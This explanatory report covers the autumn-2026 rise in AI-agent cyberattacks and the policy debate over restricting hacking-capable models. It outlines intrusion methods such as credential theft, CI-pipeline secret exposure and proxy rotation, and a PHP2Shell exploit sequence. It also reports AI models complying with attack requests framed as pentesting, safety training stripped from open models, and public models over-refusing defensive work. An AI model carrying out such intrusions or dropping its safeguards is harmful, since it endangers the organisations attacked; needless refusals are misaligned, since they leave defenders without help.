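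The sharpest increase in any official count comes from Japan. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than 7. Reports can increase faster than break-ins, because a single intrusion at a supplier may lead many of its customers to file one. Many of the reported breaches may have involved AI.

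Security firms reported a similar surge. At the end of October the cloud security firm Wiz linked nine publicly disclosed incidents to AI agents. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) counts another twenty in the next three weeks and reports that requests for Wiz's help with intrusions had tripled. Wiz sells that help, and publicity about the attacks may have prompted some of the requests. On 16 November Google Threat Intelligence Group, which works with Wiz, said that attacks by AI agents had crossed "a significant threshold".

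The FBI issued another warning on 5 December. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes ARTEX as one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks. It traces campaigns against several kinds of critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement, back to at least October. The notice uses "Super Intelligence" for what other agencies call AI.

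These reports cover all break-ins, while the test concerns exploitation. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that vendors were finding and fixing far more flaws, including more than a thousand in the Linux kernel in one month, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. This is compatible with the NCSC's statement three weeks later, because an AI agent can break into a network without exploiting a software flaw.

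### How the agents got in

Wiz, for example, investigated a campaign it named ARTEX-Harvester and linked it, with varying confidence, to activity at more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November. The agents tried stolen credentials, storage left open to the public, sign-up and password-reset pages, and the services companies use to manage logins. They hid their origin by sending almost every request through a different home or office internet connection, using more than 220 addresses against a single target.

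In the break-in that McCarthy and Ramati describe in most detail, the attacker began with stolen credentials for a company's private code. The company's automated build system trusted that code and could log in to its cloud account. The attacker added branches of code that made the build system expose the passwords and keys it could access. Meanwhile, the attacker used a token stolen from an application to start a program with access to a server's entire file system. That program collected more tokens, one of which led to full control of the company's cluster of servers.

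Wiz mentions no software vulnerability in its account of this intrusion. The attacker used real credentials and permissions that the company had granted too freely. Todd, in *FBI ARTEX Alert*, describes such attacks as "logging in, not breaking in".

This pattern supports the critics' view that attackers were short of labour rather than exploits. An agent can try thousands of forgotten keys and unprotected services, which is too tedious for most human attackers. Withholding a model that can run long attacks by itself, such as Mythos Preview, might have delayed this kind of automation too, but cheaper models were good enough when the target had left a key exposed.

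Saxe predicted in July that open models would make it easier for attackers to write tools and run operations. Saxe also predicted that the models would let attackers find zero-days "in the shadows" and build reliable exploits for them. The autumn's reports match the first prediction well. The second is harder to judge because attackers try to keep such exploits secret.

### PHP2Shell

In October, attackers with a downloadable model had an unusually good opportunity to exploit PHP2Shell, a pair of vulnerabilities in the programming language PHP. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP, and the flaws let anyone on the internet run code on a vulnerable server without logging in. They affected versions going back to 2012. Security researchers had reported them after auditing PHP with OpenAI's and Google's models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the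 flaws leaked before the maintainers released the fix on 21 October.

Attackers began trying to exploit PHP2Shell before a fix was available. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), which covers a set of decoy servers from 20 October, records the first suspicious request about 16 hours before the fix. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) reports that 1,187 internet addresses had sent such requests by the evening of 25 October.

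Hardly any of these attempts are known to have worked. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*, reports that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions by 22 October, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded. Japanese banks still went offline. A day later, Kovacs (2026), in *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge*, reported that criminals who control large networks of hijacked devices had joined in, but no break-in had yet been confirmed.

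The first confirmed success was against a decoy server that a researcher had set up to attract attacks. Red Code's *PHP2Shell security flaws now sucessfully exploited in the wild* (2026) explains how the attack worked. Operating systems load a program at unpredictable memory addresses, so an attacker has to learn where things are before taking control. One request made PHP reveal a large piece of its memory, and a second used the addresses in it to run the attacker's code.

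SC Media UK reported in a 26 October headline that mass attacks "remain elusive". CrowdSec found that no public exploit worked reliably against a standard PHP installation. The number of new addresses joining in had also stayed at about 130 a day for three days. A reliable public exploit would probably have caused a steep rise.

PHP2Shell is therefore evidence against the strongest fears about open models, that they let ordinary criminals turn any fix into a dependable exploit. If GLM-5.3 had made that possible, somebody should have done it in this case, because anyone could compare PHP's old and new code, the potential targets included much of the web, and the model had been available for more than seven weeks. Epoch AI needed less than two days for each of its Firefox attacks, but it had prepared its test environment carefully, and even Mythos Preview failed to exploit some remote flaws.

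However, five days is a short test. A capable group with a working exploit would probably use it quietly against a few valuable targets instead of joining the mass attempts. Defenders also reacted unusually fast, and a less famous flaw would not get such a response. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching worldwide, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites.

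### Lambert's claim and Anthropic's warning

In *The cyber risk discourse is broken* (6 October), Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, treated the weeks after GLM-5.3's release as a test of the April warnings. He argued that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level and that little had changed in the month since. He wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos's weights had leaked in April. He expected more incidents, but as an acceleration of the existing trend rather than a new level of danger.

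He had been less certain in April. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he called an open-weight model at Mythos's level a "more nuanced" case than earlier scares about open models, because the danger to computer systems was less hypothetical. Epoch AI noted in June that other sceptics had cited OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, as a reason to think Anthropic had exaggerated. GLM-5.3 is the better test because GPT-5.5 came with restrictions on misuse.

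Lambert's post drew weeks of replies. Some critics objected that AI researchers had never predicted a true disaster. Lambert checked and found that the podcaster Rob Wiblin had predicted "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Anthropic was more guarded in its announcement, warning that if such capabilities spread, the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

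By 30 October, PHP2Shell and a series of other serious disclosures, including flaws in the software development platform GitLab, had made Lambert less confident. He still largely stood by his claim but was "nervous about it". He also doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software, and he gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability. He thought technology companies were having to work much harder, but that public infrastructure had not failed.

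Lambert's original test came too early because he wrote less than six weeks after the release, when attackers were still learning to use the model and investigators had published little. The NCSC later dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September, so the rise had probably begun by the time he wrote that little had changed.

Few attacks in September also wouldn't show that a release in April would have been harmless. The selected defenders had barely begun repairing their software in April, and by the end of August they had been doing so for almost five months. If those repairs kept attacks limited, the evidence Lambert cites against the warnings is evidence that withholding worked. But attackers in April had no ARTEX and less practice with AI agents, so they might have needed months to make much use of a leaked Mythos.

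Anthropic's warning is just as hard to check, because "could be severe" includes no date or amount of damage. The thefts in South Korea were serious for the people affected but fell well short of a national emergency. In mid-November a series of large outages hit the United States, including a nationwide halt to flights and problems at major banks. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that officials had not linked any of them to ARTEX, AI or cyberattacks. In the same week, hackers exploited a vulnerability in Optimizely, a service for improving websites, and put malicious code on sites belonging to at least 178 organisations, but it isn't possible to tell from an exploit's success whether a person or a model wrote it.

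### Four explanations for the rise

The increase in attacks has at least four possible explanations, and more than one may be true. The last is about why the increase wasn't larger.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Records that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models caused the rise | Attackers run downloaded models, and attacks jump after each capable release | Logs from attackers' own servers |
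| Better tools or resold access caused it | Attacks follow the spread of tools like ARTEX, whichever model runs them, and fall when providers cancel stolen accounts | Dates of ARTEX copies; AI companies' records of stolen accounts |
| Investigators recognised and reported more attacks | Attacks labelled as AI rise much faster than break-ins overall | Sensors unchanged since spring; new searches of old logs |
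| Five months of fixes kept the rise small | Exploitation rises less in products that defenders had searched early | Exploited flaws since September, sorted by product |

The best evidence about which models attackers used comes from the FBI, which drew on an analysis of ARTEX installations that attackers controlled. Greig reports that Chinese models were the most common, and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. They were cheap, capable enough, and didn't noticeably resist requests presented as security testing. This is evidence that open models contributed, but not that GLM-5.3 in particular did. In July AISI had found DeepSeek's V4-Pro several months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, and the cheaper Flash models are probably no better. If most attackers chose a weaker model when GLM-5.3 was free to download, their attacks probably didn't need a model as skilled as Mythos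 Preview.

Attackers also don't have to download a model to use it. Amazon's investigators found groups stealing the keys that customers use to pay for AI services, then spending the stolen credit on agents that searched for more keys. Such a group can run almost any model, open or closed. ARTEX also works with Claude and GPT models, although the developers of those models may notice the abuse and close the account.

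The spread of ARTEX fits the timing at least as well as GLM-5.3's release does, since both appeared in August. The NCSC also named five similar frameworks, so removing one of them would have done little. And a framework needs a model, so their effects are hard to separate. Suppose attackers with neither the framework nor a newer model break into 100 organisations a month. Using the framework with an older model would raise that to 200, using a newer model without the framework would raise it to 120, and using both would raise it to 400. Taking away the newer model would then prevent 200 break-ins a month, and taking away the framework instead would prevent 280. Those add up to 480, more than the whole rise of 300, because each makes the other more useful.

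In this example, the 200 break-ins that depend on the newer model are the relevant figure for deciding whether to withhold it. That number would be smaller if attackers had a substitute. If a cheaper model with the same framework would have led to 350 break-ins, withholding the newer model would have prevented only 50.

Better detection probably explains some of the increase in attacks that investigators attribute to AI. ARTEX attacks are easy to detect because the tool often labels its own activity. The FBI cites requests labelled "artex-auth-pentest", and Wiz found accounts and programs with "pentest" in their names. Once investigators knew these signs, they could recognise attacks that they would have attributed to human hackers in the spring. If the share of AI-assisted attacks they recognised had risen from 10% to 50%, the reported number would have risen fivefold with no increase in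 actual attacks.

Recognition alone can't explain the Japanese figures, however, because they count breaches whether or not anyone identified AI. The tripling of requests to Wiz suggests that more companies were in trouble, or at least feared they were. Both figures could still reflect more reporting as well as more break-ins. Sensors that have run unchanged since the spring would give a fairer comparison if researchers look for behaviour, such as the speed and order of requests, rather than the word "artex".

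The idea that earlier fixes limited the damage is the most favourable to withholding, and the hardest to establish. It fits the evidence that attackers mostly used stolen credentials and neglected systems, and that exploitation had not visibly risen by early November. But Sanabria argued in September that criminals never needed new exploits, and that would produce the same result. The early searches also missed flaws or left them unrepaired. Those used in PHP2Shell were still in PHP more than six months after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders. Mosk's counts of exploited flaws stop too early to show whether earlier fixes limited the damage.

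Logs that attackers carelessly expose may provide better evidence. Many attackers left their ARTEX control panels open to the internet, and McCarthy and Ramati studied both sides of one attack from an operator's leaked logs. Enough such logs could show which model ran each attack, whether the attacker downloaded the model or used a stolen account, and whether the model ever wrote a new exploit.

Researchers can also look for a change after November, when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. A sudden change then would be harder to attribute to a new tool or better detection than one in September, because ARTEX had already been circulating for about three months and investigators knew its signs. If attackers switch to Kimi and exploitation rises in the following months, the model is a likely cause. If they instead keep using cheap models and stolen passwords, the lack of Mythos Preview's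 most unusual skill was probably not limiting them.

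## Does withholding hold back defenders more than attackers?

Most of the attackers investigators studied in autumn 2026 used cheap models that anyone could download. Many defenders wanted a stronger model and couldn't get one, so critics say withholding holds back defenders more than attackers. The critics have a good case for independent researchers and firms in excluded countries, but a weaker one for hospitals and small businesses, which lack staff more than they lack AI models.

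### The case that restriction disarms defenders

An attacker who can't use a withheld model can download another one, steal an account or buy access from a reseller. Defenders who follow the rules have fewer options. A security team can't use a stolen account, and its employer may forbid Chinese models. A researcher who bypasses a model's blocks may lose their account. A restriction that delays attackers by a few weeks could therefore delay these defenders for much longer, and releasing the model gives more help to the side that is slower to find a substitute.

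Blocks on public models can also hold back defenders more than attackers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, completed 1.5% of the advanced security requests in a test, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. GLM-5.3 refused none of the simulated attacks that Irregular gave it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI's test exaggerates the problem for most defenders, because it includes only high-risk requests, and much defensive work consists of reviewing code and installing fixes.

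In July 2026 Saxe set out a full argument against restriction:

1. Attackers and defenders can use the same model, so what matters is which side adopts it faster and uses it better.
2. Defenders outnumber attackers and have far more of the processors that run AI. They also control the software, so they can search it for flaws before release.
3. Defenders have more to gain, because skilled attackers already get in with traditional techniques.
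4. Attackers have substitutes. Open-weight models are only a few months behind, and attackers can strip out their safety training and train them further for hacking.
5. Attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, because the developers employ teams to watch for abuse and block it.
6. Developers should therefore make closed models widely available, while monitoring for abuse and responding quickly.

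Defenders have more people and processors than attackers, but they can't always use them where attackers strike. For example, a bank's security team doesn't protect the clinic next door. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, gives the usual objection that attackers need only one working exploit, while defenders have to guard every way in. Zhang adds that defenders can't yet fully trust AI tools in the systems attackers are most likely to target, and that experts in early polls lean towards attackers having the advantage in the short term. The objection is stronger for a clinic than for a software vendor, which can remove a flaw for every customer who updates.

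Saxe's fifth step is only partly right. The 2025 espionage campaign used Claude, and Anthropic has banned hundreds of other malicious users. But Anthropic caught these users, and most of the ARTEX operators chose Chinese models, as Saxe would expect. If attackers stay away because of monitoring, wide release is safe only while the monitoring works and the developer responds quickly. Some ARTEX attacks took under three hours, so a developer that reviewed its alerts the next morning would be too late to stop them.

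Saxe and the AI companies both want monitoring, but they disagree about when to intervene. Saxe would give most people the full capability and act against those who abuse it. Anthropic and OpenAI block risky requests unless they have approved the user.

Saxe also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. The argument about monitoring can't justify this, since nobody can monitor a downloaded model. He accepts that attackers would benefit, but his main reason is that he fears a greater danger, that democracies will come to depend on Chinese models that run commands on their servers.

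His advice to defenders weakens his case a little. He wants them to concentrate on exposed administration pages, missing two-factor authentication, outdated software and accounts with too many permissions, which are the weaknesses attackers used most in the autumn. Defenders can fix nearly all of these without a model that writes exploits.

### The joint statement on open models

Microsoft, NVIDIA, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and others made a similar case in a joint statement on 24 July. They were responding to limits that the US government was reportedly considering on Chinese open-weight models (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity*). They argued that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They also warned that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders can't inspect.

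The full statement, in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), concedes that open weights carry real risks, partly because modified copies are hard to trace. More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August, including eight of Anthropic's 11 outside launch partners for Glasswing, among them Google, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Those eight evidently saw no contradiction in using a restricted model while supporting open ones, and the statement contains no request for Anthropic to publish Mythos Preview.

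The critics' objection applies better to a ban on Chinese models than to Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview. Under a ban, law-abiding American defenders would lose GLM-5.3, while criminals would keep their copies. Anthropic's decision denied Mythos Preview to attackers as well as defenders, and both could download GLM-5.3 once Z.ai published its weights.

Defenders still need somewhere to run such a model. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3, an earlier relative of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Most organisations would have to rent them or use a hosting company, and a government could order that company to stop hosting the model.

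### The reply to the critics

Supporters of withholding answer that novice attackers have the fewest substitutes. This argument was weaker in November than in April, because by November ARTEX had given beginners a ready-made tool that works with cheap models.

Restricted access also leaves evidence. OpenAI checks the identity of users who want fewer blocks, monitors what they do and makes them attest that their work is lawful. If one of them attacks a company, investigators have an account to trace, which they don't have when someone runs a downloaded model on a rented server. The risk of being traced deters people who have given their real names, but it does less to deter someone who has stolen an approved user's login.

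Selected defenders can also protect people who never use the model. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on the code of most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent for finding vulnerabilities, gives an earlier example. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July 2025 it found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, that only attackers knew about. The maintainers fixed the flaw before anyone exploited it, which protected SQLite's users even though they had no access to Big Sleep.

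### Volunteer maintainers

Many volunteers who maintain open-source software already receive more reports than they can handle. O'Shei, a software developer, argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (2026) that restricted access suits large companies but leaves independent maintainers "on the receiving end" of automated discovery tools. These tools can find flaws in large numbers. By August, OpenAI had used one restricted model to find more than 400 flaws in a single operating system's kernel that could give an attacker greater privileges.

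Volunteer maintainers would benefit from a strong model that checks reports and drafts fixes. But a general release would also have given the model to attackers and to everyone who sends the maintainers reports. It would be better to give a project's maintainers the model before anyone uses it to search their code.

Money for staff may help open-source maintainers more than access to the model. Anthropic donated $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two groups that work on open-source security, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. At an assumed $150,000 per person, that $4 million would pay about 27 people for a year. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers by November, or about 190 for each of those people. It set aside up to $100 million, 25 times as much as it donated, for use of the model.

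### Hospitals and small firms

Hospitals and small firms mostly run software written by others, so they usually can't repair a flaw even if a model finds it. Woodward and Rogoyski say such organisations face stronger attackers but lack the money and skill to use AI defences. Withholding the capability therefore takes little from them directly, and they benefit if it slows opportunists looking for easy targets.

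OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, published in September, promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support for organisations that protect essential services. OpenAI also works with security companies whose trained staff operate the model for customers. A small hospital gets the results without having to qualify for access or learn to use the model, but it still needs somebody to install the fixes.

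### Independent researchers

Independent researchers lose more than the other groups, because they do the work that the restricted models are best at. They often need a working exploit to convince a vendor that a flaw is serious. In August OpenAI offered its specialised hacking models to approved individuals as well as organisations. By late November, according to OpenAI's help pages, individuals could no longer apply, although a few had access as an exception.

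This policy protects against impostors, because a company is easier to check than a freelancer. It also turns away researchers with a long public record of reporting vulnerabilities responsibly. Since the end of August, these researchers have been able to use GLM-5.3 instead, but so have attackers, so the researchers got no head start. Before then, they were probably the defenders whom withholding delayed most.

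### Firms in excluded countries

Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled firms also affects people outside China who own Huawei equipment or Chinese-made home routers, because flaws in those products are less likely to be found and fixed early. Z.ai also gave selected security partners a head start with GLM-5.3, but it lasted only about two weeks.

A US government order in June led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which showed firms in allied countries that they could lose access too. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had to stop work mid-task. They conclude that a country can lose access to the best defensive models while attackers keep using nearly equivalent ones.

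Glasswing's membership also follows political lines. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times report naming 14 countries in the June expansion, all friendly to the United States and none in Africa or Latin America.

### Differential access

Differential access is meant to restrict a hacking capability while still letting defenders use it. Developers decide who gets the capability by weighing its danger against how much each defender could do with it. Policy researchers proposed three tiers of access in 2025.

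| Tier | Capabilities it suits | Who gets access | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower risk, or already matched by open models | Everyone, or defenders who receive subsidies and help | Few, with monitoring where possible |
| Manage access | Medium or higher risk | Defenders whose identity and purpose the developer has checked | Identity checks and limits on what each user can do |
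| Deny by default | Highest risk, such as skills that rival a state's hackers | A select few | Thorough vetting, constant monitoring and sometimes supervised use |

A defender's place depends on its maturity, meaning whether it can use the capability effectively and keep it secure, and on how many people would suffer if attackers broke into its systems or software. A major software supplier scores highly on both. A rural water company may be critical but too weakly protected to keep a dangerous tool secure, so it would need help or a simpler version. An independent researcher may not run anything critical but can protect many people by finding flaws in widely used software.

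Even the strictest access tier should help organisations that don't qualify for it. For example, a government agency could keep a powerful model to itself and use it to simulate attacks on hospitals and water companies that ask for this. These organisations would learn where they are vulnerable without having access to the model.

This plan would give independent researchers more access than the AI companies have. One of its model schemes would let many of these researchers use exploit-writing tools under monitoring. It also favours wider access once open models match a restricted one. On that principle, the case for keeping Mythos Preview's exploit-writing skill from vetted researchers became much weaker when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

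### What the companies have done

Glasswing began close to the strictest tier, with about 50 organisations, and grew to about 200 in June. New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could start. Anthropic wrote at the time that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It also wrote that it didn't have safeguards good enough for general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. A week later, it launched Fable 5 to the public with cybersecurity requests blocked.

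OpenAI's Daybreak programme has tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the separate system that screens requests to ordinary models, but the models themselves still refuse many risky requests. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for security work. The completion rates come from OpenAI's August test, and the rules are as of late November.

| Access | Who can get it | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
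| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard blocks | The public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | 95.0% |
| GPT-6 Cyber, Daybreak Red | Organisations with a further approval | Not tested |

An individual researcher who passes OpenAI's checks therefore gets almost no extra help with advanced exploit work. Blue is more useful for analysing malware, investigating break-ins and checking that a fix works. Companies that qualify for Red can't use it to serve their customers unless they join a separate partner programme.

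GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, has the tightest limits. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model wrote working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same harness. OpenAI rated its cyber capability "Critical", one level above GPT-5.6-Cyber, and plans to extend access to all Red customers. O'Shei names Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks as early users. Cisco and Palo Alto Networks were also Glasswing launch partners, so some of the same large firms get early access to each company's best model.

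Public models that block hacking requests reach the most people. Any developer can use them to review code or write a fix, but they also block defensive work that looks like an attack. OpenAI admits that its screening can stop legitimate defensive work. If a model can distinguish defense from attack well enough, nobody has to choose who gets access. In June, Anthropic called making this distinction a major challenge because the same skill can be helpful or destructive.

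### What happens to the head start as the circle widens

Defenders who join later have less time before attackers catch up. Defenders' head starts over attackers who had to wait for GLM-5.3's weights were roughly as follows:

| Defenders | Access from | Time before the weights appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing launch partners | 7 April | Nearly five months |
| Organisations added to Glasswing | 2 June at the earliest | Up to three months |
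| First GPT-5.6-Cyber users | 10 August | About three weeks |
| Professionals in Anthropic's three-tier programme | October | None |

Members who join later can still repair their systems, but they have to do it before attackers with a similar model exploit the flaws. The order of admission therefore matters as much as the final number of members. A maintainer who joins in October may have spent the summer answering reports from organisations that joined in April.

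Giving everyone access sooner would have increased the risk of a leak. Suppose each organisation has a 0.1% chance per month of letting an attacker use its access. Over five months, the chance of at least one leak is about 22% with 50 organisations and 63% with 200. With 100,000 organisations, the developer should expect about 100 leaks every month, so it has to assume that some attackers will get in and rely on finding and removing them quickly. Saxe recommends a policy close to this.

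If one member's access leaks, defenders still keep their head start over other attackers, because the developer can close the account. The developer can therefore admit more members as its monitoring improves. It should also admit them faster as an open-weight equivalent approaches, because a leak then does less harm. If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind, attackers could have something like GPT-6 Cyber between March and June 2027. Any Red customer that OpenAI admits in February would have one to four months to use the model before then.

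### Who profits from each position

AI companies can profit from calling a model too dangerous to release. Nolan reports that some analysts dismissed April's limited launches as marketing. The June expansion came a day after Anthropic revealed it had filed confidentially for a possible stock market listing, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* (2026). Free credits can also turn critical organisations into long-term customers. OpenAI's $1 billion includes discounts on its own products, so the programme may cost the company less than that.

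Restrictions on open-weight models would help the same companies by removing cheaper competitors. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open models would favour closed ones. Woodward and Rogoyski report that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying in Washington against the joint statement's position the week the statement appeared.

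The signatories have interests too. NVIDIA sells the processors that run open models, Microsoft and Amazon rent them out, and many of the start-ups on the list save money by using open models instead of closed ones. Interconnects, the newsletter in which Lambert played down the danger from GLM-5.3, also signed.

OpenAI has both supported access to AI models and restricted it. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing". OpenAI did not sign the joint statement at first, though it soon added its name. But in November it restricted GPT-6 Cyber more tightly than any of its earlier models.
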